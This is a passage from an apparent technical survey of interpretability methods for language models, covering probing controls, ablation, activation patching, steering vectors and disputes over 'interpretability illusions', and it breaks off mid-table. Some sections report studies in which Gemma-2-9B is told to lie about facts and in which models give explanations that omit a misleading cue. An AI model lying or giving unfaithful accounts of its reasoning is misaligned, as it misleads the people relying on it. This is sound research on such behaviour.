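Simple subtraction of the two scores has a flaw, which Hewitt and colleagues illustrate with an extreme case. A hidden state might encode only the parts of speech that the word itself does not determine. It would score below the baseline, since most words have one usual tag, although it holds exactly what the baseline lacks. Their conditional probing gives the probe both inputs at once:

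conditional score = score(baseline + hidden state) − score(baseline alone)

They used it to settle which of ELMo's first two layers holds more information about part of speech, a question the control tasks had left open. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). After conditioning on the word itself, they found 0.22 bits of information about part of speech in the first layer and 0.20 in the second, so the first was still slightly ahead. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that goes beyond the word itself lasted into much deeper layers than ordinary probing had suggested.

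The baseline should include anything else that could predict the answer. More repetitions make a longer video, so *RepProbe* trained a predictor on duration alone. For Cosmos-Reason2, the other model it probed, this predictor's average error was 57% of the true count, against 30% for the probe, so duration alone does not explain the probe's score. The synthetic clips all last four seconds, so duration cannot predict their counts.

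As a more basic check, researchers randomly shuffle the labels among the items and repeat the whole procedure to see what it scores when there is nothing to find. In *RepProbe* this gave an average error of 6.57, no better than guessing. Accuracy on shuffled labels can exceed the obvious guessing rate, for example when some answers are more common than others.

Shuffling cannot show that training and test items are too similar, so researchers also have to split the data by item. *RepProbe* cuts 32,233 clips from 1,038 videos. Only videos with many repetitions can supply clips with high counts, so recognising a video could help a probe guess the count. *RepProbe* therefore keeps all clips from one video on the same side of the split. Mehrafarin and Konstas did the same with hidden states taken from written reasoning, keeping the hundreds of similar states from each question in one fold.

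Researchers should also choose the layer using data not used for the final score. If eight layers held no information, the best one would still score about 58% on average on 80 yes-or-no questions, assuming their errors were independent. Choosing the layer on the same data can distort the score much more when layers really differ.

Finally, the probe and the model should be scored with the same metric on the same questions. Many studies of counting compare a probe's R² with a model's exact answers, but a probe can have a high R² and still often round to the wrong number. Venkatesh reported an R² of 0.95 for a probe on Llama-3.2-3B with lists of 3 to 15 words. If that probe's errors followed a normal distribution, it would round to the right length only about 45% of the time. At an R² of 0.997, as in the smaller Llama, it would be right about 98% of the time.

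The probe's score on the questions the model gets wrong is the most relevant one. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* reports that probes recovered the true length of wrongly answered lists 85% to 96% of the time. Always guessing the most common length among those lists would have scored 11% to 26%, and probes with shuffled labels scored about 7%. These results are much better evidence than the raw number of cases where the probe was right and the model was wrong, which was no higher than chance would predict.

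### Causal Tongue-Tie

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a large gap between what a probe reads and what the model answers, and the gap remains under most of these controls. Ding and Zhang gave nine chat models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from the CLadder benchmark. In 80 of the questions, the text contradicts common sense, for instance by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, and the correct answer is the one the text implies. They trained linear probes on questions that agree with common sense and tested them on these 80.

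| Measure on the 80 questions | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Probe at its best layer | 96.9–100% |
| Probe at layer 8 or 16, fixed beforehand | 91.9–100% |
| The model's own "Yes" or "No" | 35.0–52.5% |
| Logit lens at earlier layers | 50.0–58.3% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 63.9–69.2% |

The models did no better than someone who ignores the question. "Yes" was correct 47.5% of the time, and two of the models said "Yes" to everything. The probe trained on random labels beat 50% because some cause-and-effect pairs, such as smoking and cancer, appear in both the training and the test questions. Memorising those pairs would not account for the real probe's score, which was 30 to 36 points higher.

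The fixed layers matter because Ding and Zhang are inconsistent about how they chose the best one. The main text says they chose it on the common-sense questions, but an appendix says they chose it by accuracy on the 80 test questions. This makes little difference to the main result but a large difference in another test, where they moved a probe from CLadder to a second benchmark with invented words. The probe scored 84% and 91% on the two parts of that benchmark at layer 24, but only 51% and 61% at layer 16. They openly state that they picked layer 24 after seeing these results.

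A more serious problem is that the probe might detect only whether a question is reversed, not the causal relationships described in the text. Each question has a reversed version, which asks whether the effect causes the cause, and reversing a question changes the right answer. The random-label control could not reveal this problem because it gave both versions the same label. Ding and Zhang concede that the label partly coincides with the question's format, and they rely on a stricter set of questions that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. The probe for Qwen2.5-14B made no mistakes on those questions, but neither did the model, so the strongest evidence for the probe shows no gap between its accuracy and the model's.

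The probes also depended on wording. Ding and Zhang rephrased the 80 questions in five ways for Qwen2.5-7B and trained a separate probe on each wording. Every probe scored at least 95% on the wording it was trained on, beating the model by 26 to 46 points, but the probes averaged only 67% when tested on a different wording.

Changing the question helped this model much more than changing the answer words. It scored 26% when asked in the ordinary way whether one thing caused another, and 99% when asked to choose between two options, A and B, that stated the two possible causal directions. When only the answer words changed, to "True" and "False" or to A for "Yes" and B for "No", it scored below 40%. So the model can give the right direction when the question asks for one, which fits the claim that its hidden states contain the direction. The two-option question may also be easier.

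Ding and Zhang then tried to use their finding by pushing the model's hidden states along the main direction in which the hidden states of paired questions differ. This changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

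## Intervening to see whether the model uses the information

Ding and Zhang tried to steer the answers and failed. The model might not use the information their probe found, but they might equally have chosen the wrong layer, or adding a vector might have been the wrong kind of change. How much such an experiment proves depends on what the researchers change. Most experiments remove an activation, replace it with one from another run, or add a vector to it.

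### Removing a component or a direction

Ablation means removing part of a model's computation to see how the output changes. Researchers replace the output of a component, such as an MLP or an attention head, with a fixed value and let the later layers run as usual. In zero ablation, the fixed value is zero, as when the weekday researchers switch off the MLP in layer 30. In mean ablation, it is the component's average output over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning in the model. The choice can change the result, as it did for the suspect MLP in Venkatesh's larger Llama.

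Researchers can also remove one direction from a hidden state h and leave the rest alone. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edit is:

h ← h − (h·v)v

The product h·v measures how far h extends along v. For h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v. If v is the direction a linear probe reads, removing this component for every input makes the probe give the same output each time. Researchers can then check whether the removal also changes the model's answers.

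Ablating a whole component is an imprecise test because it can remove several kinds of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that on the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Losing any of these can damage the answer.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching lets researchers choose which of those facts to vary. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

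1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run moves towards "Paris", the replaced activation carries something that separates the two landmarks. This method is called denoising. In noising, researchers insert an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Neither method can locate the parts of the model that recognise English or a question about location, because both prompts are in English and ask about a location. Similarly, changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in the weekday question can locate the parts that handle the starting day, but not the parts that recognise that the answer should be a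 weekday.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The normalised score is:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

The patch recovered 75% of the difference between the two runs. This does not mean that the model would get 75% of questions right, or that the component holds 75% of the information. Some scores fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the scores of different components don't have to add up to 1. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference rather than the probability of "Paris", because the probability can miss components that push towards the wrong answer.

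A high score is also less informative when the patch is applied at a later layer. Replacing the entire final hidden state at the last position recovers 100% in any model, because that state is the output head's only input.

### Adding a vector

Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state, h ← h + βv, where β sets the strength. The added vector is the same for every input, whereas removing a direction subtracts an amount that depends on the input.

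Successful steering does not show that the model normally uses the direction v. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) trained steering vectors to make GPT-2 models switch between two answers, but the vectors pointed in different directions each time they repeated the training. They also tried multiplying each existing activation vector by a single learned number, which can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what is already there. For a 19-token prompt in the largest GPT-2, this method learns 912 numbers instead of 1,459,200, and it switched the answers about as well on two simple tasks. Stoehr and colleagues caution that an effective change at one location still does not prove that the behaviour arises there, because changes elsewhere may work equally well.

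### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour by itself. Patching tests narrower versions of both. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising a clean run shows whether an activation is necessary to maintain the clean answer, and denoising a corrupted run shows whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. The two tests can disagree because the rest of the model is in a different state in each.

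For example, suppose two small circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) each contain components A and B. Both components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The first circuit outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, and the second outputs 1 only if both are.

| Change | Output if either path suffices | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, no change | 1 | 1 |
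| Clean prompt, corrupt A | 1 | 0 |
| Clean prompt, corrupt A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, no change | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, restore A | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, restore A and B | 1 | 1 |

Researchers who only corrupt one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the either-path circuit, and those who only restore one at a time would conclude the same about the circuit that needs both. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the either-path pattern, in which patching any one component flips the output but ablating any one does not, can occur with any number of components from two upwards. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that noising can recover every part of a both-needed circuit but not every part of an either-path circuit.

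The smallest GPT-2 contains something close to the either-path circuit. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", and three attention heads known as name movers help write "Mary" to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), ablating all three changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

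Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the name movers in place and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranks a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. It requires knowing which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, its success rate fell to 40%.

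The backups may not be dormant. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensation comes from a link between the heads that is already active in the intact model. Either way, ablating the name movers alone makes them look much less important than they are. Their effect usually remains detectable, though, because backups tend to compensate for only part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backups compensated for about 70% of it.

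### Interaction effects

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn the disagreement between the two tests into a quantity that researchers can measure. They run the model four times, with the component clean or corrupted and everything that bypasses it clean or corrupted. Writing Y(rest, component) for the resulting logit difference, they define:

restoring effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

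corrupting effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

interaction = corrupting effect − restoring effect

They call these the pure indirect effect, the natural indirect effect and the mediated interaction. For component A in the either-path circuit, the restoring effect is 1 and the corrupting effect is 0, so the interaction is −1. In the circuit that needs both, the restoring effect is 0 and the corrupting effect is 1, so the interaction is +1.

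Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because layers add to the hidden state and earlier information flows around them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between the component and the bypass is at most the product of how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much the bypass changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later layers were linear over that range, the two effects would add, and restoring and corrupting would give the same number. Similar prompts also keep the interaction small.

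The measurements agree with this. The researchers ranked the attention heads in GPT-2 small by each effect and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the "Mary and John" task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. It was 0.15 for that task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for a year-comparison task in GPT-2 XL.

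Individual heads can change places dramatically. These three are from the "Mary and John" task with unrelated names, ranked among 144 heads:

| Head | Restoring effect (rank) | Corrupting effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9, a name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) |
| Layer 9, head 6, a name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
| Layer 5, head 5, helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) |

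The second name mover ranks near the top of the heads on one test and near the bottom on the other. Restoring only the layer 5 head has almost no effect, because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name and the heads that depend on that head's signal are still corrupted.

Patching several components together adds an interaction for every subset of two or more. In the year-comparison task, ablating one early MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of their separate effects. The 26 heads in the "Mary and John" circuit have about 67 million such subsets, too many to measure each interaction separately. Ablating those 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

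A negative interaction can reflect a backup, as in the either-path circuit, but it is not a reliable sign of one. Three backup heads with negative interactions had about the same effect whether or not the researchers had first ablated the name movers. The interaction is more useful as a warning that a component's score depends on the state of the rest of the model. Checking a single component takes only the clean run, the corrupted run and one patched run in each direction.

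### Information that is decodable but unused, and the reverse

Researchers can use these tools to compare the information a probe can decode with the information the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the whole image for the final prediction. The images contained one to ten black shapes, and the model counted them perfectly.

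In the basic test, the clean image shows objects A and B, and the corrupted image shows only A. In the middle layers, copying the activation at A's position from the clean run into the corrupted run changed the prediction from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Because A is the same in both images, its activation must carry information about the rest of the image, although linear probes on object tokens in those layers could not recover the count precisely. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were over 90% accurate, but patching those tokens no longer changed the prediction. Probes on the CLS token were about 90% accurate by the middle layers, but patching it changed the prediction only in the final layers.

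Part of this follows from the model's design. If the prediction comes from the CLS token, nothing the last layer writes at the object positions can affect it, even if a probe can decode it. The middle-layer result is more informative, though it comes from one model and 20 image pairs, and a nonlinear probe might have found a clearer count. Tests with more objects also suggest that these tokens carry only rough information. With three objects in the clean image and one in the corrupted image, patching the remaining object raised the prediction from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

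Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same mismatch within a single probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to lie about whether factual statements were true or false, and took a probe direction that separates true statements from false ones in its hidden states. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of 16,384, called features. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each one lines up with the probe direction, and then by gradient, which is how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-16 lists shared only 2 features. The two top-200 lists shared 22, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

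They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers flipped.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and by how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

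The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. A larger set of 54 features from both rankings flipped 27% of answers. The difference in flipped answers was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, and features high only in the probe ranking flipped 8.5%.

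The model did use the information this probe detected, however. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and the most effective set of 16 features was also chosen using the probe, with a method that accounted for how active each feature was. The high-gradient features did no better than the probe-aligned ones, so a gradient is also a poor substitute for an intervention. The flips did not make the model more truthful. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the features clearly affects the answers, but mostly by pushing them towards "False".

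The sharpest contrast between probes and interventions comes from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied models trained on both images and text. For each model, the researchers computed the direction from the average image representation to the average text representation, then removed it while the model answered text-only questions. One task was to say whether instructions such as "turn left" and "take two steps" lead back to the start. The control task was to evaluate logical expressions.

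| Measure | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, image-understanding path |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the full hidden state | 100% | at least 99.9% |
| Probe on the text–image direction alone | 100% | 73% |
| Extra damage to navigation from removing that direction | 33.2 points | −7.3 points, no clear effect |

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one layer lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raised logic accuracy by 5.6, which gives the 33.2-point difference. In BAGEL, Zhang and colleagues also removed 16 directions at once. This lowered accuracy more on logic (32.3 points) than on navigation (19.7), so they still had not found a part of the hidden state that specifically served navigation.

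The full probe's near-perfect score means little in either model, because the probe only had to tell which task a prompt came from, and the two tasks use different words. The researchers therefore trained new probes on navigation questions alone, to predict whether the path ends ahead of or behind the start. These scored 84% for Chameleon-7B and 83% for BAGEL, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. For a third model, Emu3, the probe scored 90%, but the model itself answered only 12% to 18% of the same questions correctly. The paper concludes that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. However, that probe worked best at the embedding layer, which comes before the layers that could have followed the route, so it may have relied on simple cues in the wording.

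A direction can also strongly affect a model's performance even when a probe extracts little information from it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe using the text–image direction distinguished navigation from logic tasks only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 83% for random directions. Yet removing the text–image direction over the early layers cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81% to 53%. The probe and removal results are only loosely comparable, because one of the probe's two tasks was navigation, which removing the direction barely affected in this model.

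### What a positive or a null result supports

A positive result covers only the prompts tested and does not rule out other routes to the same behaviour, as in the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues. An intervention shows that the model uses the content a probe reads only if the output changes in the way that content predicts. If researchers patch the state for "Friday" into a question whose answer is Monday, the model should answer "Friday" rather than some other wrong day. Even then, the model could answer "Friday" because the patch triggers a normally inactive pathway or creates an activation that no real prompt produces. The result also doesn't show where errors come from, since a model can use a state that already holds the wrong day.

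A null result is weaker evidence, because many things besides an unused activation can cause one. Another component may compensate, or the effect may appear only when researchers restore several components together. Researchers may also be using the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues first computed a text–image direction for Chameleon-30B without passing real images through the model, and removing it had no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When they recomputed the direction from real images, removing it cut navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0%, while logic accuracy barely changed, from 55.6% to 55.2%.

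The size of the test also matters. Removing the new direction from a later block of layers in the same model had an average effect of zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.0 to +5.6 points. This rules out an effect as large as 33 points but not one of 5. A null result is more convincing when the same method finds an effect elsewhere in the model, and when also removing the likely substitutes still changes nothing.

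The model may therefore still use the direction Ding and Zhang steered along, even though their steering failed. Adding the text–image direction to Chameleon-7B's hidden states also gave no reliable improvement, but removing it had made the model miss more than a quarter of the navigation questions.

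## Controls that make an intervention count as evidence

Removing almost anything from a model makes it worse at something, so Zhang and colleagues tested logic questions alongside navigation questions. Interventions that change the answer exactly as researchers predicted call for similar caution, because the change may come from a general disturbance, a pathway the model does not normally use, or activations that no real prompt produces.

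### Disturbance from any foreign activation

A drop in accuracy after an intervention can mean very little. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), removing the two, four or eight directions that a probe used to read distance barely affected a small transformer trained on bracket sequences, while removing the same number of random directions lowered its accuracy substantially. A researcher who had removed only the random directions, believing that they encoded some feature, would have mistaken the drop for proof that the model depended on that feature.

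Patching has the same problem. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) adds a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." Option X is always wrong. Eftekharizadeh then uses a second prompt to ask the model why it chose X, to find out whether the explanation draws on the cue or only on the answer.

In one test on Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first token by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue. Activations from a run whose cue named a different option shifted them by 0.189, so the first shift was not good evidence that the explanation uses the cue. The patch had put activations from the cue's words at positions that belonged to other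 words, which disturbed the model whatever the cue said. Eftekharizadeh then corrected the alignment with a neutral sentence of the same length as the cue. After this correction, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers often don't know which direction to patch, so they train one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answers in the intended way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) shows that DAS can find such a direction even in a component that the model doesn't use for the task.

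For a direction v of length 1, the patch changes only how far the activation extends along v:

h(target) ← h(target) + (h(source)·v − h(target)·v)v

Suppose a component has two activations. One is 1 when Mary comes first in the sentence and −1 when John does, but it doesn't affect any later part of the model. Makelov and colleagues call such an activation causally disconnected. The other is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every normal prompt, but changing it would affect later layers. The model sends information about name order by another route, so this component plays no part in the task.

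The source prompt produces the activation (1, 0), and the target prompt produces (−1, 0). Patching along v = (0.71, 0.71) replaces the target's component along v, −0.71, with the source's, 0.71. This adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), to the target activation, giving (0, 1).

| What the patch copies | Target's activations afterwards | Change in the dormant activation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole component | (1, 0) | 0 |
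| The disconnected activation alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The dormant activation alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction halfway between them | (0, 1) | 1 |

The difference in the disconnected activation has set the dormant activation to 1. If this causes later layers to produce the other name, the patch appears to show where the model stores the order of the names.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small, in the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, and earlier work had found no role for it. The researchers trained one direction inside this MLP and another in the hidden state after layer 8, then patched between prompts that differed only in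 the order of the names. A successful patch makes the model prefer "John", and a reduction of more than 100% in the logit difference means that it does so on average.

| What the patch copies | Reduction in the logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
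| Whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's output weights cancel its disconnected part, so that part cannot affect the rest of the model by itself. But removing it from the direction learned in the MLP eliminates most of that direction's effect, as in the two-activation example, while the direction in the hidden state loses little of its effect.

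Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on an MLP with random weights, added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, and found a direction with an even larger effect. So the direction's success depends more on the MLP's position in the network than on what the MLP has learned. They expect such cases to be common, because an MLP has about four times as many internal activations as the hidden state has entries, which leaves many disconnected directions. They recommend searching the hidden state instead, and checking how a patch works as well as whether it changes the answer.

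### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers behind DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these directions as facts about how networks represent information, which interpretability methods ought to find. They repeated the experiment and got broadly similar results, flipping about 70% of predictions by intervening on the hidden state and 4% by intervening on the MLP. Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the paper that the reply criticises.

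One objection from Wu and colleagues is that removing the disconnected part of a direction, the part that the output weights cancel, can make a good direction look bad. Their example is a network whose three hidden activations are x, 0 and x for an input x. The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so the network copies its input through the third. Patching the third activation from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives 5, as it should. After the disconnected part is removed, the patch gives only 1.8.

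This result depends on the remainder having a length of 0.45. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic does not support this. The example still doesn't show that the test works, because a suspect direction that mixes the first two activations also gives 5. With only one output, both directions leave the same remainder, so this network is too small to show whether the test can distinguish them.

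Wu and colleagues also count flipping 4% of predictions as finding nothing. They point out that a logit difference can shrink substantially without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads share this task, so no single component should be able to flip many answers. That is a fair defence of the measure, and most researchers would consider the MLP important given a 47% reduction in logit difference.

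The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall. There, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained on one example may be fitted only to that example's answer. Makelov and colleagues themselves say the effect seems strongest with small training sets.

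The remaining dispute is mostly about whether we can learn something about the model from a pathway that only a patch can activate. Such a pathway does show what the model could do. But explaining why a model gives wrong answers in ordinary use requires a pathway that operates in ordinary use, and the patch to the MLP did not identify one.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general explanation. It proves that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-activation example, patching along (0.71, 0.71) changes the dormant activation by 1, patching along (0.71, −0.71) changes it by −1, and patching along both leaves it unchanged.

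Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for DAS, keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to select parts like these. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way in the final hidden state moved the answer to a film-review question three times as far as replacing the whole state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

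They recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned one. Searching the hidden state, as Makelov and colleagues advise, is not a complete safeguard, because learned directions exceeded the whole-state effect at most of the hidden-state sites that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested inside the models, including some where replacing the whole state had no significant effect. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful somewhat exceeds the whole-state effect, at 140.7% against 123.6%. Instead of searching for large effects, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for parts of the hidden state that vary nearly independently. It argues that this avoids the problem because a mix of disconnected and dormant components depends heavily on what lies outside it.

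### Activations the model never produces

In the two-activation example, the patch set the dormant activation to 1, a value it never takes on a real prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often create such unnatural states. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the origin, although each value is natural on its own.

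In tests, three common methods all produced states that differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. The methods were adding the difference between two class averages, rebuilding hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, and a variant of DAS. This is harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect later layers. For example, if a later layer depends only on whether a number is positive, changing that number from 2 to 5 does not affect the result.

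Grant and colleagues built a small network that shows a harmful case. It sorts inputs into classes A and B using three hidden units, and answers A if any of them is active. For an input (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), the third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The two natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), so the third unit is 0 for both.

The natural B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The researchers add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to turn B into A. The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 while the other two stay at 0. The network outputs A, but only through a unit that is never active for a real A. The second B input also becomes an A, but through a unit that real A inputs use, and a success rate of 100% would not show this difference.

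Such a change can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate number represents the context, and natural inputs never produce the answer C when that number is below 1. After the intervention on the first B input, the network answers C whenever the number is above 0.75. Researchers who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see the intended A every time.

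Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to DAS training. It measures how far each patched state is from a target, the average of natural states that have the values the patch is meant to produce. If a patch should turn "Tuesday" into "Wednesday" in the question about 45 days, the target is the average state from real prompts with "Wednesday" and "45".

A small penalty moved patched states in a 7-billion-parameter language model closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. On a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a modified version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of patches succeeded with either method. The directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of their training. Grant and colleagues caution that staying closer to natural states reduces the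 risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it. They have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

Researchers can at least measure how far a patched activation is from natural ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), made for models that score other models' replies, does this using the mean and spread of natural activations. By default it flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged activation as suspect if the patch also has a sizeable effect. It would be safer to set this threshold from the distances of natural activations, because if they follow a normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, a typical one is already about 32 from the mean on this measure.

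### A matched null for each kind of evidence

Eftekharizadeh separates four claims that researchers often treat as equivalent:

present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used

The cue is present if a probe can read it. Its effect is attributed if a few components account for most of it, and a site is perturbable if changing it moves the output. The explanation causally uses the cue only if its content depends on which option the cue named. To test this last claim, researchers compare their intervention with a matched null, a control built by the same procedure at the same site but without the identity of the cue:

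specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched null

In the misaligned patching test, the specificity was 0.194 − 0.189 = 0.005. The right null depends on the kind of evidence, because each kind has a different alternative explanation to rule out.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Control | Result for the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for producing any text | Other components of the same type, in the same layers and of similar general importance | 1.85 times the effect of random matched components; the plan required 2 |
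| Copied activations move the output | Any foreign activation would | Activations from a run with a different cue, or with a neutral sentence of equal length | No detectable difference between cues |
| A direction predicts the cue | The model stores the cue but does not use it here | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels, or a random one with matched geometry | Scrambled labels reproduced most of the largest effect |

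The experiment suits this purpose because the cue clearly affects the answer. With the cue, three models chose the wrong option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, and their explanations mentioned it in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. These results don't show whether the cue influences the explanations without being mentioned.

For the direction test, Eftekharizadeh estimated how a hidden state changes when the cue names one option instead of another. On new questions, the estimates predicted these changes with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the relevant direction from the hidden state or replaced its value with the value from a run with the other cue. In Qwen3-1.7B, neither intervention had a detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacement had about 0.01% of the effect of actually changing the cue, which is too small to matter much even though the interval excluded zero.

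Erasing the direction had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, where R² was 0.95. Eftekharizadeh repeated both controls with three random seeds.

| Direction erased | Effect | Typical size of the edit, relative to the cue direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the real cue labels | 0.0028 | 1 |
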